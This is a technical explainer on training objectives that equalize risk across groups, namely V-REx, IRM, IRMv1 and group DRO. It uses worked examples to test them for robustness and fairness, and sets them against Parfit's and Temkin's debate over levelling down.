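*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) notes that any method of inferring causes from equal risks requires the causal model itself to have equal risks across groups. This condition fails if some groups have noisier outcomes.

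Theorem 1 applies to linear systems in which each variable is a weighted sum of its causes plus independent, normally distributed noise. The loss is squared error. The outcome is Y = Σ γ_i X_i + ε, where γ_i is zero for any input that is not a direct cause, and the model predicts Σ b_i X_i. For each input, there are three environments, and an intervention fixes that input at a different value in each. Under these conditions, if all the risks are equal, then b_i = γ_i for every input.

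To prove it, let a_i = γ_i − b_i, so that the model's error is Σ a_i X_i + ε. Suppose some of the a_i are not zero. Among those inputs, choose one, X_j, that does not affect any of the others, and let S be the rest of the error. Fixing X_j at a value x does not change the distribution of S, so the risk is

E[(a_j x + S)²] = a_j² x² + 2a_j E[S] x + E[S²]

This is a quadratic in x, so it takes any given value at no more than two points. The three environments that fix X_j therefore can't all have the same risk. This contradicts the assumption, so every a_i must be zero.

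Equal risk under two interventions is not enough to show that a model is correct. Suppose Y = 2X + ε, where the noise has variance 1, and a model predicts 1.5X. Its risk is 1.25 both when X is fixed at 1 and when X is fixed at −1. In a third environment, with X fixed at 3, its risk rises to 3.25, and this difference reveals the error.

An earlier method, invariant causal prediction, requires the whole distribution of errors to match across environments. Theorem 1 requires only the mean squared errors to match, but it also requires three times as many environments as inputs, each produced by fixing a single input. Ordinary datasets rarely contain such environments. Hospitals differ in many ways at once, and demographic groups are not produced by fixing one input at a time.

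*Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* (Eastwood, Robey and colleagues, 2022) gives conditions for recovering the causal predictor that don't require particular interventions. In effect, the environments must differ enough that no other linear predictor has risks that are equal across environments and as low as the causal predictor's. This condition is more general, but it comes close to assuming the conclusion.

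The causal model may also have a higher risk than another model in every training environment. Suppose Y has mean 0, variance 1 and no observed causes, and two inputs, X_1 and X_2, equal Y unless an intervention fixes them. Each of six training environments fixes one input at 0, 0.5 or 1. A model that averages the inputs has risks of 0.25, 0.31 and 0.50 at these values. It has the lowest worst-group risk of all predictors of the form b_1X_1 + b_2X_2, so group DRO selects it. The only equal-risk predictor of that form is the causal model, which always predicts 0 and has a risk of 1 everywhere. It does better than the averaging model only if an intervention fixes an input more than about 1.7 away from zero. At 3, for example, the averaging model has a risk of 2.5.

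Theorem 2 drops the assumption of linearity. It requires that the loss be a strictly proper scoring rule, which means that only the true probabilities minimize the expected loss, and that the environments include every possible intervention on the inputs. Under these conditions, according to the theorem, the lowest-risk predictor among those with equal risks across environments gives the true distribution of the outcome given its causes, at every input.

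The causal predictor has the same risk in every environment because its expected loss is the same at every input. Any other predictor is wrong at some input x, so its risk is higher than the causal predictor's in the environment that fixes the inputs at x. It therefore can't be the equal-risk predictor with the lowest risk.

The theorem requires uncountably many environments, and Krueger and colleagues offer it only as an insight into how equal risk relates to causes. It also gives no reason to prefer equal risk to group DRO. With the same environments, minimizing the worst-group risk also selects the causal predictor, because every other predictor has a higher risk in at least one environment. Theorem 1 does distinguish the two methods, as the example with six environments shows.

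### COSTLY and CHEAP inputs

Equal risk can also help under covariate shift, where only the mix of inputs changes. In an example by Krueger and colleagues, a model must label each input as COSTLY or CHEAP, but has no information about which it is. Labelling a CHEAP input COSTLY has a loss of 2, and labelling a COSTLY input CHEAP has a loss of 4. If a share q of the inputs is COSTLY and the model answers CHEAP with probability p, its risk is

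2(1 − p)(1 − q) + 4pq

(The paper describes p as the probability of answering COSTLY, but the formula only works with the labels swapped.)

At p = 1/3, the risk is 4/3 for every q. At any other p, the risk depends on q, so two environments with different shares have equal risks only at p = 1/3. This value is also the minimax answer, with the lowest worst-case risk over all possible shares, because a smaller p raises the risk above 4/3 when every input is CHEAP and a larger p does so when every input is COSTLY.

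Suppose the training environments have COSTLY shares of 0.1 and 0.2. ERM always answers CHEAP, with risks of 0.4 and 0.8. Group DRO does the same, because CHEAP is the better guess in both environments. In a new environment with a COSTLY share of 0.9, always answering CHEAP has a risk of 3.6, while the equal-risk answer still has a risk of 4/3. V-REx always answers CHEAP until β exceeds about 9.2, and approaches the equal-risk answer, p = 1/3, only as β becomes very large.

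Equalizing risk more than triples the risk in the better training environment, and it helps only if the COSTLY share rises above 1/3. Eastwood and colleagues argue that worst-case methods in general are too conservative, because the worst case is often unlikely. They treat training and new environments as draws from the same distribution and minimize a high quantile of the risk, such as the level that 90% of environments stay below. As the quantile approaches 100%, their method also leads to equal risks.

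The example also depends on the model being unable to tell the two kinds of input apart. If it could, it would label both correctly, and the mix would not matter. Covariate shift is mainly a problem for models with limited capacity or limited data.

### What the argument offers fairness

By this argument, equal risk makes fairness somewhat more stable when conditions change. Suppose a model has risks of 0.2 and 0.4 in two groups, and the worse-off group's conditions move further from the other group's, doubling the difference between them. The worse-off group's risk rises to 0.6, and the gap in risk doubles from 0.2 to 0.4. If both risks had been 0.4, they would have stayed at 0.4. Equal risks also keep the average risk the same when the groups' shares of the population change.

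This stability does not extend to changes unlike the existing differences between the groups, such as a new disease that affects only one of them, or to groups that were not used as training environments.

Robustness can be a partial reply to the objection to levelling down. If a model does worse in the better-off group because it has stopped using an unreliable shortcut, people in future environments may benefit. But a flexible model that can recognize the group from its inputs can also equalize the risks by making more mistakes in the better-off group. This flattens the risk plane just as much but may not benefit anyone.

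The robustness argument gives a reason to equalize the risks only if conditions might change, so it is not a reason to value equality itself. Someone who considers unequal risks unfair would object to them just as much if conditions were certain never to change.

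## The case for IRM: the same optimal predictor in every group

Under the equal-risk standard, a model should have the same average loss in every group. Under the rival view behind IRM, it should make the same prediction from the same evidence in every group, and that prediction should be the best available in each. A model that meets this second standard may be fair even if its risk differs between groups.

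Suppose a lender gives each applicant in groups A and B either a high or a low score. In both groups, 90% of applicants with the high score would repay, and 50% of those with the low score. The high score goes to 80% of group A but only 30% of group B. If the lender predicts that everyone will repay, it is wrong about 10% of the high scorers and 50% of the low scorers, so the error rate is 18% in group A and 38% in group B. V-REx penalizes this gap. On the view behind IRM, the score is fair because it implies the same chance of repayment in either group. A defender of equal risk can reply that the lender chose what to measure, and chose measurements that predict repayment less well in group B.

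### What IRM requires

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, turned the idea of a shared best reading into a training method, IRM. They split the model into two levels. A representation Φ turns the inputs into features or a score, and a classifier w turns the result into a prediction. Training solves

minimize Σ R_e(w∘Φ) over Φ and w

subject to: in every environment e, no other classifier applied to Φ has a lower risk than w

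"Invariant Risk Minimization" opens with an example that has a cause X_1, an outcome Y = X_1 + noise, and an effect X_2 = Y + noise. X_1 and the noise in Y each have variance 10 in one environment and 20 in the other, while the noise in X_2 always has variance 1. The best linear prediction from both inputs puts a weight of 0.91 on X_2 in the first environment and 0.95 in the second, so no single rule is optimal in both. If the representation keeps only X_1, the best prediction is X_1 itself in both environments.

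For squared error and the usual classification losses, the constraint means that the expected outcome given the representation, E[Y | Φ = h], is the same in every environment where Φ takes the value h.

The paper ends with a dialogue between two students, one of whom suggests using groups of people as environments. The best way to treat people with similar relevant features would then be the same in every group. The students don't connect this to any particular fairness criterion.

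The constraint does not restrict predictions at values of Φ that occur in only one group. A representation that encodes a person's group therefore satisfies the constraint automatically, and the model can use a separate rule for each group. Anyone who thinks a fair model must ignore group membership would need to add that requirement separately.

### When a shared reading gives equal risk

Suppose the whole distribution of the outcome given Φ is the same in every group, not just its mean. The expected loss at each value h is then also the same in every group. If r(h) is this loss and P_e(h) is the share of group e with the value h,

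R_1 − R_2 = Σ_h (P_1(h) − P_2(h)) r(h)

The risks can differ only if the representation Φ has different distributions in the two groups. Even then, they are equal if all values of Φ are equally hard to predict from, or if the differences happen to cancel. For the lender, the formula gives 0.5 × 0.1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = −0.2, which is the gap of 20 percentage points.

*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) shows that this can lead IRM to the wrong model. In its example, the outcome is 1 or −1, and two inputs each take the values −1, 0 and 1. Given the first input alone, the expected outcome is 0.3 times that input, and the same is true of the second. Both rules hold in every environment, but no rule that uses both inputs does. The first input has the same distribution in every environment, so its rule always has a loss (half the squared error)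 of 0.47. If the second input is 0, and therefore uninformative, in a share z of cases, its rule has a loss of 0.455 + 0.045z.

In training environments where z is 0.1 and 0.2, the second rule has the lower loss, so IRM selects it. The second rule's loss rises above 0.49 in a new environment where z is 0.9. The variance penalty is zero for the first rule and positive for the second, so V-REx with a large enough β selects the first.

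IRM also requires only that the mean of the outcome given Φ be the same in every group. The spread around that mean can still differ between groups, unless the outcome is yes-or-no, in which case the mean determines the whole distribution. In the opening example of Arjovsky and colleagues, the predictor X_1 has a squared error of 10 in one environment and 20 in the other, so V is 25 for the predictor that IRM should find. They deliberately allow such differences because the amount of noise in the outcome doesn't affect which prediction is best.

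A stronger constraint would require the joint distribution of outcome and representation to be the same in every group. This guarantees equal risk, but Kamath and colleagues point out that it cannot be met when the distribution of the outcome differs between groups.

### The IRMv1 penalty

IRM in its full form is hard to solve, because checking the constraint means finding the best classifier in every environment each time the representation changes. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore propose a practical version, IRMv1. The representation now produces the prediction f directly, and the classifier is just a number w that multiplies it. For each environment, let

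g_e = the derivative of R_e(w × f) with respect to w, at w = 1

IRMv1 minimizes

R̄ + λ × (1/m) Σ g_e²

where λ is the weight on the penalty. (The original has sums in place of both means, which gives the same model for the same λ.) The scale factor has to stay at 1. If training could change it, a smaller representation and a larger w would shrink the penalty without changing any prediction.

If g_e is negative, scaling all the predictions up slightly would reduce the risk in environment e, and if it is positive, scaling them down slightly would. When the loss is convex and g_e is zero, no rescaling can reduce that risk. Requiring a zero gradient is much weaker than the full constraint, which requires that no other function of the representation, not just no multiple of the classifier, has lower risk.

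For squared error,

g_e = 2(E[f²] − E[fY])

with both expectations over environment e. When the gradient is zero, E[fY] equals E[f²], and the risk simplifies to

R_e = E[Y²] − E[f²]

Even when the IRMv1 penalty is zero in two groups, their risks are equal only if E[Y²] − E[f²] is the same in both groups.

### IRMv1 in the two-group example

In the earlier example, where a model predicts the same number t for everyone, multiplying the prediction by w gives risks of 0.1 + w²t² in group 1 and 1.3 + (1 − wt)² in group 2. Their derivatives at w = 1 are

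g_1 = 2t²

g_2 = 2t(t − 1)

Both are zero only at t = 0, so a dominant penalty selects that value.

| | t | Risk in group 1 | Risk in group 2 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM (λ = 0) | 0.5 | 0.35 | 1.55 | 1.2 |
| IRMv1, λ = 1 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 1.86 | 1.7 |
| IRMv1, λ very large | 0 | 0.1 | 2.3 | 2.2 |

The IRMv1 penalty almost doubles the gap and raises risk for the group that was already worse off. V-REx instead raises t, which shrinks the gap because the gap is 2.2 − 2t. IRMv1 therefore can't be relied on to equalize risk.

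The solution t = 0 isn't a shared best reading either. Because the model has no inputs, its representation is the same for everyone. The expected outcome is 0 in one group and 1 in the other, so no model of this kind satisfies the full IRM constraint. The IRMv1 penalty is still zero at t = 0, because zero times any scale factor is zero. Arjovsky and colleagues recognize that an all-zero representation has no penalty, and rely on the average risk to rule it out. When λ is very large, the average risk has too little weight to do so.

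The result also depends on where the outcome scale places zero. If we subtract 1 from every outcome, the two means become −1 and 0. IRMv1 again predicts zero, but this now corresponds to t = 1 on the original scale, with risks of 1.1 and 1.3. The gap in risk is therefore 2.2 on the original scale and 0.2 on the shifted one, even though the people and the information are the same. ERM and V-REx give the same model on both scales.

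If the model's inputs include which group a person belongs to, it can predict 0 in group 1 and 1 in group 2. Both gradients are then zero, the full constraint holds, and each group has its lowest possible risk. The risks are still 0.1 and 1.3, because the noise differs between the groups.

### IRM and sufficiency

For a yes-or-no outcome and a representation that is a single score, the IRM constraint is equivalent to sufficiency, which requires a given score to correspond to the same probability of a yes in every group. Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2021) noticed this link in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*.

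The sufficiency gap measures violations as the difference between two groups in the expected outcome at the same score, averaged over cases. Colored MNIST, a set of tinted digits, has two training environments, in which colour matches the label in 90% and 80% of the images. A classifier that uses only colour therefore has a sufficiency gap of 0.1. IRMv1 also penalizes this classifier, because the best scale for its predictions differs between the environments.

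The IRMv1 penalty does not always minimize the sufficiency gap when the representation is a single score, although Creager and colleagues also say that it does. A counterexample by Kamath and colleagues, which simplifies Colored MNIST to two clues, shows why.

The label is 1 or −1 with equal probability. Shape, also coded as 1 or −1, matches the label 90% of the time in both training environments. Colour matches it 80% of the time in environment 1 and 75% in environment 2. The loss is half the squared error, and IRMv1 has a very large λ. The last row of the table is for a new environment where colour matches the label 10% of the time.

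| | ERM | IRMv1 | Full IRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of prediction when shape and colour agree | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| Size of prediction when they disagree | 0.45 | 0.29 | 0.80 |
| Loss in environment 1 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| Loss in environment 2 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| Loss in the new environment | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.18 |

Every prediction has the same sign as shape. Full IRM ignores colour and predicts 0.8 times shape. IRMv1 relies on colour even more than ERM does and performs worse in the new environment.

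Suppose the prediction has size a when the clues agree and size b when they disagree. If the IRMv1 penalty is zero in both environments, then either a = b, in which case the predictor ignores colour, or a + b = 1.25. The bad solution, with a = 0.956 and b = 0.294, meets the second condition. Its predictions are too large when the clues agree and too small when they disagree. These errors offset each other, so the best overall scale factor is still 1.

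When this model gives a score of 0.29, the label has a 69% chance of being positive in environment 1 and a 75% chance in environment 2. So sufficiency fails even though the IRMv1 penalty is zero. The ERM model distinguishes the same four combinations of shape and colour and therefore has the same sufficiency gap, so IRMv1 does not reduce the gap here.

Creager and colleagues prove a narrower result for yes-or-no outcomes. For a fixed model, the division of examples into two environments that maximizes a softened IRMv1 penalty also maximizes the violation of sufficiency. This is useful for finding groups that a model treats differently, but it doesn't show that a model with a small penalty is nearly sufficient.

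### Why V-REx passes this test

Adding training environments doesn't help IRMv1 in the counterexample if colour matches the label more than 72% of the time in all of them. The same failure occurs whenever shape predicts the wrong label in less than about 14.6% of cases. In the original Colored MNIST, shape predicts the wrong label in 25% of cases, and IRMv1 finds the right model with unlimited samples.

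V-REx with a very large β also finds the right model in the counterexample. An environment where colour matches the label half the time is an extrapolation from the two training environments, with weights of −5 and 6, so a model with equal training risks has the same risk there. Colour carries no information about the label in that environment, so the lowest possible risk is 0.18, and only the model that predicts 0.8 times shape achieves it. Every other model with equal training risks therefore has a training risk above 0.18.

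The ERM model's risks differ by only 0.011, so the shape-only model has a lower V-REx objective only when the penalty weight β exceeds about 800. The argument also requires shape to be equally reliable in both environments. If it isn't, the shape-only model has unequal risks, and a large β no longer selects it.

### Too few environments

A different criticism applies to both methods. Rosenfeld and colleagues also study observed inputs that are linear combinations of stable and varying features. They prove that IRM then recovers the best stable model only if there are more environments than varying features. Otherwise, some model that uses the varying features satisfies the IRM constraint and has a lower average risk than the best stable model, so IRM selects it.

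With two environments, two varying features are enough to produce a combination that looks stable. Suppose the label y is 1 or −1 and each feature is a multiple of y plus independent noise with variance 1. The first feature has a mean of 3y in environment 1 and y in environment 2, and the second has the reverse. Each feature's relation to the label changes, but their sum has a mean of 4y and a variance of 2 in both environments. Nothing in the training data distinguishes the sum from a stable feature. In a third environment, where both features have a mean of −2y, the sum has a mean of −4y, so a predictor that learned to rely on it will usually choose the wrong label.

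A model that adds this sum to the genuinely stable features has a sufficient score, and its risk and best classifier are the same in both training environments. The IRM constraint therefore holds and V is zero. Its average risk is also lower than the stable model's, so it has a lower V-REx objective at every β.

When the amount of noise differs between environments, the combination of features that satisfies IRM generally has unequal risks, so V-REx penalizes it. But Rosenfeld and colleagues construct another combination that has the same error rate in every training environment. If the varying features are informative enough, a model that uses only this combination has a lower V-REx objective than the best stable model, at least under zero-one loss.

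This is a serious problem for fairness, where there may be only two or three groups and dozens of features whose meaning varies between groups. Collecting data on more people from the same groups doesn't help, because the result already assumes unlimited data from each.

In the nonlinear case described earlier, even many environments may not be enough. The proof uses a model that relies on stable features near the training data and switches to the ERM solution elsewhere. If a share p of the training inputs lies where the model uses the ERM solution, its error rates in different environments can differ by at most p, so V is at most p²/4. With many varying features, p is extremely small, and so are both penalties. To rule out such a model, we need environments that cover the range of conditions in which the model will be used. Rosenfeld and colleagues note that ordinary ERM could then be expected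 to do just as well.

### What the penalties do to a feature the model barely uses

The two penalties also affect a feature differently when the model has only begun to use it. Wang, He and Cui (2026) analyse this in *From Objectives to What Models Learn* with Landau theory, which physicists use to describe transitions such as the onset of magnetism. They approximate each training objective near the point where the model ignores a feature. The approximation applies at the start of training from small weights, and at the end if a penalty has almost removed a shortcut.

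In the simplest case, the model predicts kX, where X is the feature and k measures how strongly the model uses it. With half the squared error as the loss, the risk in environment e is

R_e = L_e − c_e k + q_e k²/2

where L_e is the risk of always predicting zero, c_e is the mean of XY and q_e is the mean of X². For small k,

IRMv1 penalty ≈ (mean of c_e²) × k²

V-REx penalty ≈ (variance of c_e) × k², if L_e is the same in every environment

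For the simplified version of the original Colored MNIST, the coefficients of k² are:

| Feature | c_e in the two environments | IRMv1 | V-REx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Colour | 0.8 and 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.01 |

At first, IRMv1 penalizes the use of any predictive feature, stable or not. V-REx penalizes only the use of features whose relation to the outcome varies, but the coefficient for colour is tiny, which again shows why β may have to be very large.

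For shape alone, where q_e is 1, the full IRMv1 penalty is k²(0.5 − k)². It is zero at k = 0 and at the correct value, k = 0.5, but positive in between. If λ is above 16, gradient descent from a small positive k stops before it reaches 0.5. At λ = 100, it stops near k = 0.01, and the model hardly uses a perfectly stable feature. One way to avoid this is to train without the penalty first. In their Colored MNIST experiments, Creager and colleagues, following Arjovsky and colleagues, train the model for several hundred steps before applying the IRMv1 penalty. V-REx has no such barrier, because V is zero for shape at every k.

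V-REx loses this advantage if L_e differs between groups. The penalty then has an extra term, −2Cov(L_e, c_e)k, which lowers the penalty when the model uses a feature that helps most in the group with the higher initial risk. In the two-group example, always predicting zero has a risk of 0.1 in group 1 and 2.3 in group 2, and raising t helps only group 2. V-REx therefore pushes t up from zero, while IRMv1 pushes it back toward zero.

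Wang and colleagues also predict that V-REx will gradually shrink a shortcut but never remove it at any finite β, provided L_e is the same in every environment. In their model, k is the product of two weights, so the V-REx penalty is fourth-order in those weights and doesn't affect whether the model starts to use the feature. Penalties with a second-order term, such as one on differences in the average representation, can remove a shortcut completely. Their experiments with small networks broadly agree with these predictions. The theory covers one feature or a few interacting ones, and is less informative about large networks that must first discover their features.

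### Combining and relaxing the penalties

Since the penalties fail in different cases, using both may help. *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization* (2022) proposes IRMX, which treats the ERM loss, the IRM penalty and the V-REx penalty as separate objectives. It looks for Pareto-optimal solutions, where no objective can improve without making another worse.

In the counterexample with shape and colour, the bad IRMv1 solution has unequal risks, so V-REx penalizes it. IRM can in turn penalize some forms of levelling down. If a model equalizes risks by adding errors to its predictions for the better-off group, a given score no longer means the same thing in both groups. But a model can also level down by ignoring some of the evidence about the better-off group, which the IRM penalty does not prevent because the scores can still be accurate on average.

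It can also be impossible to make both penalties zero at once. In the two-group example with a single prediction t, the IRMv1 penalty is zero only at t = 0, while the risks are equal only at t = 1.1. Any compromise depends on the penalty weights, and *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization* acknowledges that an extra penalty can make tuning harder.

Another approach is to require a shared optimal predictor only within clusters of environments, as *Balancing Fairness and Robustness via Partial Invariance* (Choraria, Ferwana and colleagues, 2021) proposes. This keeps information that is reliable in some environments but not in all. It is a weaker fairness rule than IRM because the same score may mean different things in different clusters, and whoever chooses the clusters decides which groups' scores must mean the same thing.

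*FAIRM* (Li and Zhang, 2024) keeps invariance across all the training environments and uses it for both fairness and generalization. Its guarantees hold for finite samples but require the training environments to be diverse enough, and a handful of demographic groups may not be.

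## What equality costs in average risk

ERM with equally weighted groups minimizes average risk, so making the risks more equal can't lower the average and usually raises it. With V-REx, the increase depends on the weight each group gets during training. These weights also help show whether the worse-off group gains anything in return.

### The weight on each group

Suppose one group's risk, R_e, rises slightly while the others stay the same. The average risk rises by 1/m as much. The variance V changes because this group's distance from the average changes, and also because the average itself moves, which changes every group's distance from it. The effect of the moving average is proportional to the sum of all the deviations from the average. That sum is always zero, so only the group's own term is left, and V changes at the rate 2(R_e − R̄)/m. Multiplying this by β and adding the effect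 on the average gives

w_e = (1/m)[1 + 2β(R_e − R̄)]

The groups' gradients have the same weights, so each training step is the same as a step on a weighted average of the risks whose weights change at each step.

Groups above the average have more weight than in ERM and groups below it have less. The weight falls to zero at 1/(2β) below the average and is negative beyond that. For three groups with risks of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.7, the weights are:

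| β | Group with risk 0.2 | Group with risk 0.3 | Group with risk 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| 2.5 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| 5 | −0.33 | 0 | 1.33 |

At β = 5, the objective improves if the predictions for the first group get worse and nothing else changes.

Malekmohammadi and Yu (2024), in *Semi-Variance Reduction for Fair Federated Learning*, derive the same weights for federated learning, in which many clients, such as phones or hospitals, train a shared model without pooling their data. They note that all the weights are positive only if β is less than 1/(2(R̄ − the lowest risk)). This limit rises as the risks get closer to each other, so a weight that is negative early in training may be positive by the end.

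A negative weight is a bigger problem if it persists until training ends. Suppose there are two groups, with weights of −0.1 and 1.1, and training ends where the gradient of the objective is zero. Then 1.1 times the gradient of R_2 equals 0.1 times the gradient of R_1, so the two gradients point in the same direction. Unless they are both zero, a small step in the opposite direction would lower both risks. With three or more groups, a negative weight doesn't prove that every group could do better, because a change that helps one of the other groups may harm another.

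### The two-group example with a penalty

In the earlier example, a model predicts the same number t for everyone, and the risks are 0.1 + t² and 1.3 + (1 − t)². The gap between them is 2.2 − 2t, so V is (1.1 − t)² and the V-REx objective is

1.2 − t + t² + β(1.1 − t)²

Its slope is zero at

t = (1 + 2.2β)/(2 + 2β)

| β | t | Weight on group 1 | Risk in group 1 | Risk in group 2 | Average | Gap |
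|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 1.55 | 0.95 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.74 | 1.34 | 1.04 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1.10 | 1.30 | 1.20 | 0.2 |
| 20 | 1.07 | −0.07 | 1.25 | 1.31 | 1.28 | 0.06 |
| Very large | 1.1 | −0.1 | 1.31 | 1.31 | 1.31 | 0 |

The prediction t always equals the weight on group 2, because the best single prediction for groups with means of 0 and 1 is the weighted average of those means. When that weight exceeds 1, the prediction is higher than either group's mean.

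The gap is 1.2/(1 + β), and the average risk exceeds its minimum by 0.36(β/(1 + β))². Early reductions in the gap therefore raise the average risk less than later reductions of the same size. Halving the gap from 1.2 to 0.6 adds 0.09 to the average risk, while closing the last 0.2 adds 0.11.

As β increases to 5, group 2's risk falls by 0.25 in total, while group 1's rises by 0.75. The trade-off gets steadily worse. At t = 0.5, group 1's risk rises by one unit for each unit that group 2's falls. At t = 0.8 it rises by four units for each unit, and close to t = 1 large increases in group 1's risk barely reduce group 2's.

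Beyond β = 5, the penalty equalizes the groups' risks only by raising both. Group 1's risk rises from 1.1 to 1.31, and the risk of group 2, which the penalty was supposed to help, rises from 1.3 to 1.31.

The group DRO solution is t = 1. Group 2 has the higher risk at every t below 1.1, and its risk is lowest at t = 1, so no other prediction has a lower worst-group risk. MM-REx allows negative weights down to λ_min, which moves the solution past t = 1 and makes the two risks exactly equal at λ_min = −0.1. V-REx only approaches equality, because the gradient of its squared-gap penalty shrinks as the gap closes.

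Higher training risks can be worthwhile if the aim is robustness. In the Colored MNIST experiment of *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, the worst-group training risk was lowest at a coefficient of 100 (a β of 50 in this report's notation). Larger penalties made the model rely less on colour, which helped in an environment that reversed the link between colour and label. If the groups and their circumstances stay the same, larger penalties don't bring this benefit, and the case for the last steps towards equality has to be moral.

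### The levelling-down objection

The philosopher Derek Parfit set out the classic objection to such steps in a 1991 lecture, *Equality or Priority?* (Parfit, 1995). If it is bad in itself that some people are worse off than others, then the disappearance of inequality must be in one way a change for the better, however it comes about. Many people find the implications absurd. A disaster that left the better-off as badly off as everyone else would be in one way good, even if it helped no one. It would also be in one way better if all sighted people went blind, even though this would do nothing for people who are already blind.

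Parfit objects to the claim that there is anything good about levelling down, so it is not enough to reply that nobody would actually blind the sighted. Most egalitarians are pluralists, who value people's welfare as well as equality, and they can agree that levelling down is wrong overall. But Parfit (2012) argues that we should reject a theory that is implausible about which facts can make outcomes better or worse, even if its overall verdicts are acceptable.

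Parfit's alternative to egalitarianism is the priority view, on which "benefiting people matters more the worse off these people are". The two views often favour the same policies, but for different reasons. On the priority view, a benefit to someone who is badly off matters more because of how badly off that person is, regardless of how well off others are. Similarly, people at high altitudes would find it just as hard to breathe if nobody lived lower down. Making the better-off worse off therefore has no value unless it helps someone.

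The objection also doesn't apply to the egalitarians Parfit calls deontic, who think that we owe people equality but don't think that inequality makes the world worse. They can say that the worse-off have a claim to be raised to the level of others, but not to have others lowered to theirs. By that standard, a hospital might owe group 2 the move from t = 0.5 to t = 1 in the two-group example, but nobody would have a claim to the move from 1 to 1.1.

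### The egalitarian reply

Larry Temkin accepts the conclusion that others find absurd. In *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, he argues that the objection gets its force from a false principle, which he calls the Slogan: whatever makes an outcome worse in some way must also be worse in some way for somebody. The Slogan implies that inequality can't be bad if it harms nobody.

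One of Temkin's counterexamples is about desert. Suppose that saints live well and sinners live even better, and that the saints' lives would have been no different if the sinners had fared badly. The sinners' good fortune is worse for nobody, but many people think it makes the outcome worse in at least one respect. If justice can matter in this way, so can equality. Temkin thinks it is unfair, and therefore bad, for some people to be worse off than others through no fault of their own. He doesn't think we should blind everyone to make them equal, because equality matters somewhat but is not all that matters.

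He also borrows an argument from Ingmar Persson against people who adopt the priority view to escape the objection. On this view, a benefit to a badly-off person improves the world more than an equal benefit to a well-off person. Since the benefits are equal, the difference in value can't come from how much anyone gains. People who accept the priority view therefore also value something beyond what is good for particular people, and can't easily fault egalitarians for doing so.

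Parfit partly agrees. He doesn't believe that anyone deserves to suffer, but he concedes that "it would be good for no one" is not a sufficient reason to reject the idea that some people do. He concludes that the levelling-down objection has great force but is not decisive. Someone can therefore still value equal risk for its own sake, but can't claim that a model with equal risks is better overall whatever its average risk.

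### The view behind each objective

These positions correspond quite closely to training objectives, if we treat a lower risk as a benefit to the group:

| Objective | Moral view | t in the two-group example |
|---|---|---|
| Average risk | Utilitarian: equal benefits count equally | 0.5 |
| Average of the squared risks | Priority view | 0.70 |
| Worst-group risk | Absolute priority for the worst-off | 1 |
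| Average risk plus βV | Pluralist egalitarian | 0.5 to 1.1 |
| V alone | Pure egalitarian | 1.1 |

Parfit describes Rawls's difference principle, which gives priority to the worst-off, as an extreme version of the priority view. Minimizing the average of the squared risks is a milder version. It gives a group more weight as that group's risk rises, whatever the risks of the other groups. In V-REx, a group's weight depends on how far its risk is above or below the average, so its weight can fall just because another group's risk rises.

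Pluralist egalitarians have to decide how much equality matters compared with welfare, and Parfit says they have no principled way to do this. Choosing β is the same problem in numerical form. Parfit compares three outcomes: everyone at a welfare of 150; half at 199 and half at 200; and half at 101 and half at 200. Most pluralists would rank the second outcome first and the third last. If we score each outcome by its mean minus β times its variance, any β between about 0.0002 and 198 gives this ranking, so such clear cases hardly narrow the choice.

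Parfit also distinguishes strong egalitarians from moderates. Strong egalitarians think a loss of equality can make an outcome worse overall even if some people gain and nobody is worse off. Moderates think the gain always outweighs the loss of equality in such cases, but they can still reject large gains to the better-off if the worse-off lose. For example, they might rank half at 100 and half at 200 first, everyone at 100 second, and half at 70 and half at 200 last. A β between about 0.008 and 0.02 gives this ranking.

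No fixed β is moderate for every possible gap, though. If everyone starts at the same level and half of them gain x, the mean rises by x/2 but the variance rises by x²/4, so the overall score falls whenever x exceeds 2/β. Parfit defends the moderate position on the grounds that gains in welfare and losses in equality roughly "march in step" in these cases. That holds if inequality is measured by the standard deviation, which also rises by x/2. A penalty on the standard deviation with a weight below 1 is therefore moderate for two equal groups at any gap. V-REx is moderate only while the gaps are small enough for every group's weight to stay positive.

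The correspondence has limits. Parfit writes about how well people's lives go, and assumes that each unit is an equal benefit to whoever receives it. A risk is a loss averaged over many people, and reducing it by 0.1 may matter far more to one group than to another. The group with the higher risk may also be better off in every other way, in which case the priority view gives no special reason to help it.

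### Levelling down by default

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) argue in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* that much of the field has unintentionally adopted what they call "strict egalitarianism by default". If researchers measure fairness only by the gap between groups, any way of closing the gap looks like progress.

They illustrate this with an imaginary system that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases among Black patients than among white patients. The developers can reclassify some Black patients from low to high risk, starting with those about whom the system is least confident. The system then catches more cancers but also raises more false alarms, and the developers can continue until any further loss of accuracy would be unacceptable. If a gap remains, they can close it by reclassifying white patients from high to low risk. This leaves more white patients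 without follow-up and helps no Black patients.

This happens because requiring equality doesn't set the level at which groups should be equal. Developers usually choose the most accurate model that meets the fairness condition. Equalizing the share of cancers detected then loses the least accuracy if decisions change for the least certain cases in both groups, lowering one group's detection rate and raising the other's.

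To see how common levelling down is, Mittelstadt and colleagues ran standard examples from two software toolkits. With Fairlearn on the Adult dataset, each of three fairness criteria raised the disadvantaged group's rate and lowered the advantaged group's. They found the same pattern with AI Fairness 360 on a German credit dataset. These are trades between groups, and Mittelstadt and colleagues acknowledge that the results don't show whether the advantaged group's loss was necessary. They also cite a clearer case of levelling down, a computer vision study by Zietlow and others in which most fairness methods lowered the average detection rate for every group.

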